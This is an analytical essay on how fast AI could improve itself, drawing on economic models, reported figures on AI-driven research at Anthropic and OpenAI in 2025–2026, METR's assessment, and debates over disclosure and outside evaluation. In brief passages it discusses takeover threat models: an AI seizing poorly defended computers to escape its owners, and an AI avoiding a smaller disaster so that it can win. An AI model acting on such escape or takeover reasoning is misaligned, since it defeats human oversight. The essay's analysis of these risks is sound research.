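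A project can ignore outside research with little loss only while it makes far more discoveries than everyone else combined. Suppose that a hundred equally productive laboratories each publish one discovery a month. A laboratory that ignored the others would miss 99 per cent of the discoveries. If it then built an AI that made it a thousand times as productive, the others would supply only about 9 per cent. But if the others soon had AI that made them five hundred times as productive, their share would return to about 98 per cent.

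A local takeoff therefore requires a large lead that lasts. According to Hanson, such leads tend to shrink when competitors learn about each other's work, share technical standards or buy inputs from each other, and to grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices. He thought the winners in the transitions to farming and industry gained less of an advantage over others than the winners at the origin of life, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

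### How much of the work does the AI do?

Drexler described a scale from improvement by the whole world to improvement by the system alone. Bostrom named a point on this kind of scale the "crossover", where the system's own work starts to contribute more to its improvement than people's work does.

The simple equation from the 2021 debate, dA/dt = h + rA, can put numbers on this scale. Humans contribute h to each year's progress and AI contributes rA, so the AI's share of the work is rA/(h + rA). If h is 1, r is 0.1 and A starts at zero, the share rises as follows:

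| Quality of AI, A | AI's share of progress | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | about 1 year |
| 10 | 50% | about 7 years |
| 100 | 91% | about 24 years |
| 1,000 | 99% | about 46 years |

The human share halves about every seven years and never reaches zero. Crossover comes when A is 10, but the curve has no kink there. In this model, an "external" takeoff gradually becomes an "internal" one, so any dividing line between the two has to be chosen.

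A high AI share also doesn't imply fast growth. In this example, A grows by 110 per cent a year when AI does 9 per cent of the work, and by 11 per cent a year when AI does 91 per cent. Human work adds more to the growth rate at first because there is so little AI to improve.

Adding the human and AI contributions is a substantial assumption, because it means that AI can replace people completely. When A is 100, losing half the human work would slow progress by less than 5 per cent. If progress were instead proportional to the square root of h multiplied by rA, the same loss would slow it by 29 per cent, however good the AI was, and progress would stop if people did nothing.

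To judge how much the loop needs from outside, one has to know both what fraction of the research AI carries out and how much progress would slow if humans contributed less. The slowdown depends on whether AI can do the remaining human tasks or only makes them more valuable.

### Can software improve itself on a fixed supply of chips?

The strongest argument that a self-improvement loop could need almost nothing from outside concerns software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues consider an intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips. A company can use improved software in its own research almost immediately, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

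Chan and colleagues' estimate of the available AI labour shows why human researchers might soon matter little. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If an AI that used tokens at that rate could match an expert, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, but even 2 million is far more than the few thousand researchers that such companies employ.

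Whether this workforce could keep accelerating its own progress on a fixed supply of chips depends on the research equation Ord discusses. Growth is faster than exponential only if λ, the benefit of extra research labour, is greater than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

The ratio λ/β is the number of doublings of software efficiency that each doubling of research labour supports over time. If the ratio is 1.5, each doubling of efficiency provides enough labour for another one and a half doublings, so progress accelerates. If it is 0.5, each doubling provides enough labour for only half a doubling, so progress slows.

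*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) and by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) suggesting that better software doesn't sustain an acceleration if research labour stays constant. A sustained acceleration therefore depends on the extra labour that AI provides.

Most estimates suggest it could. *GATE* (2025), a paper modeling how AI automation affects the economy, reports that Erdil and colleagues found a ratio of about 1.25 for software in fields such as computer vision and chess. According to Chan and colleagues, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research.

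The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's figures to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes four and a half months. Each later doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. *GATE* uses defaults of 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for β. With those values and the same first doubling, a tenfold speed-up would take a little over six years.

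The value of 1.40 for λ is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, although Chan and colleagues say that researchers may duplicate one another's work. Ord's version of the equation limits λ to at most 1. Reducing λ to 1 while keeping the same ratio lengthens the wait for a tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 23.

The data behind these estimates are limited. In two of Ho and Whitfill's three areas, the 90 per cent interval includes ratios below 1. They measured research labour by counting the people who published papers. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew very fast, so some of the gains counted as software progress may have depended on bigger computers. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, which could make them too low. Economists have tested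 equations like this one mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, and this one may not apply to an AI workforce of millions.

### Could experiments hold everything up?

AI researchers need to run experiments as well as think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a public model. If millions of AI researchers had to share the same supply of chips, many of them might be left idle.

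In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power, a measure called the elasticity of substitution. In a model where researchers need experiments at the scale of the largest current systems, the estimate was about zero. In that case, ten times as much labour achieves nothing extra without more computing power.

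More efficient algorithms don't automatically let researchers run more useful experiments. Suppose an experiment needs 1 per cent of the computation of the largest training run. An algorithm that is twice as efficient halves the computation needed to repeat the old experiment. But it also allows the same chips to train a system that would previously have needed twice as much computation, and researchers now want to know what works at that larger scale. The two effects cancel, so the number of useful experiments they can run stays the same.

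Whitfill and Wu leave open the possibility of an explosion on existing chips. AI labour may be enough if researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large systems. They can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and AI might find better ways to do it. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues think nobody can settle the question without more data.

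The benefits of a discovery may also depend on having more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where T is the computing power used for training and A is the quality of the algorithms. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 unless T also rises.

There is some evidence that recent algorithmic progress has helped large systems more than small ones. This may be because companies expected to have more chips every year, so their researchers looked for methods that work best on many chips. An AI with a fixed supply of chips might look for different methods.

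### Is the present loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress has become a "self-sustaining acceleration", by which they mean that AI can speed up its own progress even if outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, do not grow. They measure AI progress by Epoch's Capabilities Index.

Their calculation follows one trip round the loop. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that tripling effort triples efficiency. They also estimate that tripling efficiency raises a model's score on the index by about 7 points. To sustain the acceleration, those 7 points must at least triple research productivity, which requires a gain of roughly 15 per cent for each point.

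The best available estimate is that engineers' productivity rises by about 9 per cent for each point a model gains. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives the 9 per cent figure, but reaching the threshold would take a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answer is very likely too high, so they conclude that feedback loops aren't currently strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

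A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. On these figures, each improvement leads to further improvement a little over half as large. If that continued for long enough, AI would more than double the rate of progress that outside inputs could sustain alone.

The conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates besides the one they use. If we keep their other assumptions, the threshold moves as follows:

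| How much algorithmic efficiency improves in a year | Productivity gain needed for each point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times (first stage of training, largest systems) | about 18% |
| 3 times (the figure they use) | about 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | about 13% |
| 10 times (all stages, highest estimate) | about 7% |

The highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point, would already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but it is probably too high. The threshold may also be higher than Cunningham and colleagues think, because they assume that research effort triples each year, and AI labour may recently have made it grow faster. They describe their calculation as very rough and say that the gain from each point is probably rising. It is reasonable to conclude from the evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration has not yet begun, but the margin is narrow and uncertain.

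### Why the loop might lose strength

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to AI development without setting off a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he argues that friction will weaken the loop at every stage, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect.

He argues, in part, that AI is best at narrow research tasks. An AI agent can run many experiments to reduce a single measure of error, but a leading model has to improve on many measures at once, and people have to find it more useful. In his experience, over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He also remembers the excitement about automated machine learning when he was a doctoral student, between 2017 and 2022, but says it never changed his job.

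Lambert is equally doubtful about the value of millions of AI researchers. One person can get a lot of use out of three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone could for 300. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar ideas. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI did 90 per cent of a project instantly and the other 10 per cent took as long as before, the project would go only ten times as fast.

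Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within software. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, reducing the cost of that process to almost nothing cuts the total cost by only about half. They call the resulting burst of progress a "growth spurt".

These limits count against the idea that almost nothing besides the AI matters. In Lambert's example, AI might do nearly all the measurable work, but the small share left to humans would still be indispensable and would determine how fast the project went.

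Lambert's argument relies partly on how people use AI now. If the problem is that one person can't supervise 300 agents, a better AI might supervise them instead. He expects AI supervisors to run into the same problem, but he doesn't show that they would do so at the same point. His claim that current methods won't produce a new paradigm is also hard to test until someone finds one. Cunningham and colleagues share some of his doubts, but accept that an AI built for narrow optimisation might discover a much more efficient way to learn, which could quickly lead to broader progress.

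Even a loop with heavy losses might be fast enough to matter, and Lambert himself expects AI to bring socially destabilising changes within a few years.

### Software, chips and the whole economy

So far the loop has included only software, but AI could also improve the technology of chips, and eventually produce the chips and the power they need. Each wider loop depends on fewer things outside itself:

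| What AI improves or produces | What it still needs from outside |
|---|---|
| Software | Chips, power, money and any research tasks that AI can't do |
| Software and chip technology | Factories, power, money and time to build |
| Software, chips and most of the economy behind them | Natural resources, and people who allow the expansion |

Better chip technology could relieve a shortage of computing power. Davidson, Basil Halperin and others (2026), as reported by Chan and colleagues, modelled software and hardware research together. They found that automating both fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. The result doesn't show how likely this is, because nobody yet knows which tasks those will be or how much they will slow progress.

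In the widest loop, better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which improve the AI further. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop could sustain its own acceleration even if algorithms never improved. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in capability raises income by 2 per cent, spending on chips and data rises in line with income, and a 2 per cent rise in that spending improves capability by more than 1 per cent. Each round then produces a larger gain than the last.

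AI companies already run a version of this loop when they use revenue to buy chips. But investors still fund most of their spending, based on what they expect AI to do later. The loop also needs consent from people outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Widening the loop changes what counts as outside input. An AI-run economy that made its own chips and power would need very little from outside, so it would be close to the "internal" end of Drexler's scale. But it would include mines, factories, power stations and a lot of trade, which is closer to what the commenter meant by "external". The software loop, by contrast, could run inside one company's data centres with few people involved, but it would depend completely on chips that others had made.

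### Needing nothing new and needing nothing at all

Under the definition used by Cunningham and colleagues, the AI can still depend on outside inputs, as long as those inputs don't have to grow. For example, a software loop running on a fixed supply of chips still needs those chips, a constant supply of electricity, cooling, repairs and owners who leave the machines on.

Suppose an AI in one data centre doubled the efficiency of its own software every month for a year, with no new chips and no human research. Efficiency would rise about 4,000-fold. One could reasonably explain that rise by looking at almost nothing besides the AI, because nothing else had changed, but the power supply would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to stop it.

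Leaders of AI companies decide which projects get computing power, and Lambert thinks they are unlikely to give an AI billions of dollars' worth to use in complete isolation. Even if people contribute no ideas, they can affect a takeoff by deciding what the AI is allowed to use.

Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that an AI might try to escape this dependence by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defending them against other AIs. It would no longer need its owners' permission, but it would still run on machines and electricity that other people supplied.

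A software loop also needs new chips eventually. Chan and colleagues note that the ratio λ/β must eventually fall below 1, because there are limits to what any software can do on given hardware. Progress would then slow unless the AI got more or better chips. If it could by then speed up chip design and production, the software loop could lead into a wider one that includes hardware. Otherwise, the AI would have to wait for new factories.

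## What did people inside and outside AI companies see in 2025 and 2026?

During 2025 and 2026, staff at the leading AI companies handed much of their programming to AI, and then a growing part of their research. Outsiders had to judge the period from released models, business surveys and economic statistics, most of which changed far less abruptly.

The companies themselves produced most of the inside figures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself* and more in September, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* OpenAI described its own research in *Research acceleration* (2026). METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. On 5 November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October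 2026* (2026), whose main findings appear in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| View | Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Inside | Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic, through Mint |
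| Inside | Days of agent work for each day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation | below 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 | OpenAI |
| Inside | Pace at which Anthropic's models improve | 1 (the baseline), before October 2025 | about 1.9, since October 2025 | METR, through The Indian Express |
| Outside | Epoch's Capabilities Index | 14 to 15 points a year, from 2024 | much the same pace, 2026 | Epoch AI |
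| Outside | US firms that use AI | about 18%, November 2025 | about 22%, July 2026 | US Census Bureau |
| Outside | Code changes saved on GitHub | about 19 million a week on average, 2025 | 275 million a week, mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| Outside | Christiano's test of world output | undecided | still undecided, late 2026 | Christiano's definition |

Only Anthropic's pace and Epoch's index measure roughly the same thing, and even they cover different models.

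### Claude's share of Anthropic's work

Anthropic got the figure for code by counting the lines merged into its production software that it could trace to Claude. The true share is probably higher, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not credited to Claude include files that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but their estimates also include scripts and experimental code.

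The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much faster the company moves, since AI could write all of a company's code without speeding up its progress. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

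Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined what eight times as much code implies for research. Assuming that the new lines were as good and as concise as the old ones, he found that a researcher's output more than doubled in every standard economic model he tried. For example, if research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code exactly doubles it. If output depends more strongly on code, it more than doubles. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. The assumption about quality seems the easiest to doubt, because an AI may write a longer program to do the same job.

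Anthropic's September figure covers research as well as programming. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had automated them.

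The grades come from Epoch AI and run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Claude "leads" a task at AL4, meaning it can do most of the task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Over 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, but none had reached AL5.

Steady improvement in Claude could have produced the index's sudden rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. Suppose that tasks vary in difficulty along a bell curve, and that Claude leads every task below a certain difficulty. If Claude's ability rises by the same amount every three months, the share of tasks it leads might go from 1 per cent to 7, then 26, 58 and 85 per cent. The share rises fastest when Claude's ability passes the middle of the curve, where most of the tasks are. Nobody knows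 whether Anthropic's tasks follow such a curve, so these figures aren't a forecast.

Anthropic chose the measure, supplied the records and used its own AI to grade them. A separate Claude model may also overlook the same things as the first, such as how much a human contributed to a task by rejecting a bad approach early on.

Figures for working hours can mislead too. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study in which AI agents' total working hours overtook humans' in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a human to give instructions, make a decision or approve something. If the sixfold figure includes this waiting, the agents were active for about 1.2 hours for every human hour.

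The same study found that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10 per cent of employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Human attention was becoming a major limit on how much work the agents could do.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed, so two people could disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

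OpenAI supported the announcement with data on how its researchers work. It counted every eight hours of agent running time as one day of work, which gave 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek noted in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that takes eight hours to do what a person could do in one still adds a full day to the total.

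Other evidence is closer to what a working self-improvement loop would need. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed tasks assigned by researchers, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. Active experimenters also ran more experiments each, but the company's computing power had grown a lot too. That growth doesn't as easily explain why researchers posted fewer requests in a main technical support channel, or why a team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments.

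People still directed much of the work. They intervened at least once in over half of even the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its figures for code and experiments, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

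### How much of this showed outside?

Progress as measured by Epoch's index was fast and continuous in 2025 and 2026. The index began rising faster in 2024 and has gained about 14 to 15 points a year since. A forecast made at the start of 2025 by extending that newer trend would still have been close in September 2026, even though Claude's share of Anthropic's code grew from almost nothing to over 80 per cent over the same period.

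METR's public measurements look more dramatic. They track the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months in the past. Its examples are Claude Opus 3 at about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 at about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours a year after that. These three examples alone imply a doubling time of under three months in the first year and about four in the second. They fit the claim that progress is faster than the old trend, but they don't show progress speeding up further once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code.

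Most people don't follow either measure. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) that the year's progress had been astonishing but less visible to most users than before. He cited a report that OpenAI's improvements no longer mattered much to the average ChatGPT user, because existing models already answered that user's questions well enough. The largest gains were in coding agents, which few journalists or policymakers used. The best result on METR's measure had risen from 41 minutes to nearly three hours within a year.

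The Census figure for the share of US firms that use AI also rose without a dramatic jump, by about four percentage points in eight months, though that is quick for a business technology. However, this measure counts a firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters the same as one that runs thousands of agents, so use could grow enormously within the 18 per cent of firms that already had AI without changing the figure.

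Change was much less calm on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share software. Its users saved roughly a billion changes to code in 2025. By mid-2026 they were saving 275 million a week, about 14 times the previous year's average, and the company was struggling to expand fast enough. Many of these changes may be trivial, since an AI agent can save its work any number of times. But the rise happened on a public platform and was as abrupt as anything Anthropic or OpenAI reported from inside their companies.

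AI companies' revenue is another exception. It has grown much faster than the share of firms that use AI, as one would expect if existing customers are buying far more of it. By November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This makes it hard to argue that nothing has changed outside the laboratories. It is weaker evidence about the self-improvement loop, because customers also pay more when companies buy more chips, hire more people or find new uses for the same model.

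Under Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before it first doubles in one year. Neither doubling has happened, so the past two years don't support either a slow or a fast takeoff in his sense. If output grew by 3 per cent in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25 per cent in each of the next three years to double between the end of 2025 and the end of 2029. AI research is such a small part of the world economy that an AI company could double the pace of its research several times before anyone noticed a change in world output.

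### Did Anthropic's progress really speed up?

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models. The writer Benjamin Todd considered several explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* A single result could be noise, or Anthropic might have caught up on an index where it had been behind. The company might also have used an unusually large amount of computing power. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large, and Anthropic couldn't keep increasing size at that rate. Training might also have begun to produce general skills that help on many agent tasks at once.

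The last explanation Todd considered was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were now progressing three times as fast. He doubted this, which was reasonable at the time, because one model wasn't enough evidence to tell a new trend from a lucky year.

Anthropic's estimates then rose through the autumn. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document that accompanies a model) reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR estimated 1.9 in November, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

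METR's figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. It was higher than the Haiku card's mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a one-off step and that the pace before and after it was ordinary. Thezvi had always doubted this reading but considered it defensible until METR added the unreleased models.

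So two people could use similar indexes over the same months and disagree about whether the trend had broken, because one had seen models that the other hadn't. The indexes also cover different companies: Epoch follows the best models from any company, while Anthropic's figure covers only Anthropic's models. A company that starts behind can speed up by catching its rivals, even if the overall frontier moves no faster.

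METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it considers this number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, which counts against Todd's second explanation as an account of the whole period. At METR's central estimate, the 80 per cent share means that AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. That is less than a doubling, so METR's best guess is compatible with Anthropic's September finding. The upper end of METR's interval is not compatible with it, because AI alone would then have raised the pace by a factor of about 2.4.

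METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. Its broader conclusion is a range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more kinds of research.

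Employees' own estimates were far higher. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, staff with access to the most capable internal model put the figure at about 12 times in informal polls, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Staff answered them quickly, and a programmer who works 12 times as fast may only leave more code waiting for someone else to review. Anthropic had already found that human code review was delaying its work.

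People also disagreed about whether METR's result was a surprise. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a large one. Thezvi thought it had been obvious for some time. Even for the surprised forecasters, this was a small break from trend by historical standards. A company that makes 1.9 years of progress in one year is about eleven months ahead of its old trend, and AI Impacts counts a jump as moderate only once it reaches ten years.

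### How closed is the loop?

METR found that Anthropic's research still advances mainly through people who use AI as an assistant. AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. When Anthropic's June report appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a "bait and switch" because it showed people programming faster, not a system improving itself. Tom's Hardware added that Anthropic hadn't separated the effect of the self-improvement loop from that of computing power, data and human research. METR tried to fill that gap with its 80 per cent figure, but the figure doesn't settle Marcus's objection, because AI can cause most of an acceleration while people still direct every project.

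A speed-up of this size also doesn't imply that the loop could sustain itself. In the simple model where each improvement leads on average to m others, a factor of 1.7 corresponds to an m of about 0.4, well below the threshold of 1. The real m may be higher, because the latest improvements haven't had time to have their full effect, but METR's central estimate doesn't require a loop that would continue without people. This agrees with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who used different data.

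Anthropic has tried something closer to a closed loop on a small scale. In April 2026 it published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic scored the work by how far it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

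The result is impressive, but the experiment covered only part of the loop, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production models.

Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part of research to hand over to AI. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked models to propose the next step. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. In a repeat of the test using moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. The models are getting better at correcting researchers' mistakes, but that is much easier than replacing their good decisions.

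METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within a year. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. If the conclusion is right, the gap between a self-improvement loop that includes people and one that doesn't could narrow quickly. The evidence up to November 2026 doesn't show that anyone has closed that gap.

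### Models that only insiders could use

Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before releasing it, and the company's charts give separate dates for internal access and release. In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Outside mathematicians could read and check the results, but they couldn't give the model their own problems.

METR found more unreleased models at Anthropic, including three it calls Models 2, 3 and 4. It reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. None was public in early November, so Model 2 had existed for at least three months by then. The practice isn't new, since METR also identified a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

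The dates show roughly how often Anthropic completes a large model, but they aren't the generation times that Ord wants companies to report. The company may have trained some of these models in parallel, in which case Model 3 didn't help to build Model 4.

A delay before release can hide an acceleration from outsiders if the delay grows. If outsiders always got models three months late, they would see the same curve as insiders, three months later. But suppose a company has recently doubled its pace, and over the next twelve months the delay lengthens from three months to nine. Outsiders then see only six months of the company's work in that year. At the doubled pace, this equals a year of progress at the old one, so the pace looks unchanged to them.

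Meanwhile the best internal model's lead over the best public one would have grown from half a year to a year and a half of progress at the old pace. There is no evidence that any company's delay has grown this much. But the example shows that public benchmark scores can't rule out an acceleration unless we also know how old the models are.

Announcements of a pause can be just as hard to interpret from outside. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model because early tests suggested that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. According to figures that OpenAI chose to publish, the computing power it used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week, but researchers made up for about 85 per cent of that decline by shifting computing power to other models. Without those figures, an outsider might have concluded that research had slowed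 far more than it had.

### Who could look inside?

Companies decide almost all of what outsiders learn about internal models, and their reports haven't always been adequate. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't properly support its view that the danger from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could do all of it. METR later found a similar problem in Anthropic's next public risk report, in August, which it judged to have understated the acceleration already under way, according to KSL.

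Better disclosure rules could help outsiders follow progress inside AI companies. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies, including itself, to track publicly how close they are to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has promised to publish its automation index regularly, as The Business Times reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. But an index of who does the work wouldn't show how good the newest models are or how long staff have been using them. To follow progress despite a growing release delay, outsiders would need to know when internal use of each important model began and have comparable test results for it.

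Even honest disclosures need to be checked, and Anthropic points out that companies can hide training runs far more easily than countries can hide missile silos. METR was able to check because Anthropic let it see benchmark scores for unreleased models and interview researchers. In return, Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster.

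Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a "roadmap" and so increase the risks that worry METR. The conflict between outside checking and safety is real, although withholding the causes also suits a company with commercial secrets to protect. METR's central estimate is probably the best available, but nobody outside the two organisations can reproduce it.

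Another proposal would put outside evaluators inside the companies for longer. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the company committed to hosting evaluators from several organisations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that these evaluators are to have access to internal systems, processes and data comparable to that of employees. McCandlish said METR's assessment was separate from this plan but a good illustration of why the plan is needed.

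Evaluators with that kind of access would see new models at about the same time as the staff. They could notice a growing release delay as it happened and compare employees' claims with what the agents do. They might also get used to rapid progress, as employees do, and find each new model unremarkable. The public would get a similar view only if the evaluators could publish dates, scores and estimates of speed without the company's permission, a freedom METR didn't have in November.

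## Would "economic" and "unilateral", or other labels, be clearer?

People who talk about takeoff usually have a decision to make, and a label is useful if it helps with at least one of those decisions. Officials want to know how long they will have to prepare, safety researchers want to know whether developers can learn from early failures, and almost everyone has an interest in whether one project will become more powerful than the rest of the world. "Continuous" helps a little with each of these questions, but less than people tend to assume.

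### How long is there to prepare?

Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. Its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the world would have to handle major challenges much faster than its institutions normally work, with no time for slow trial and error. The paper adds that some solutions, such as agreements to share power after AGI arrives, are feasible only if people start on them before the explosion. A government therefore needs to know how long it will have between a warning it can't ignore and AI that could overwhelm it.

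Knowing whether a takeoff is continuous doesn't tell us how long a government has to respond to a warning. Suppose the warning comes when AI is a thousandth as capable as it would have to be to take over the world, and capability keeps growing exponentially at its usual rate. If it doubles every year, the government has about ten years. If it doubles every month, the government has about ten months, and a parliament can easily take that long to pass a single law. Both takeoffs are continuous. A discontinuous takeoff could leave more time than the monthly one if AI jumped far above its trend but stopped well short of the dangerous level, then took five years to reach it.

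A commenter on *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposed measuring takeoff speed as the time between the first incident that kills thousands of people and the first that kills hundreds of millions. Both events would be hard to miss. But the measurement starts very late, and an AI that expects to win has good reason to avoid causing the smaller disaster.

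### Can people learn from failures?

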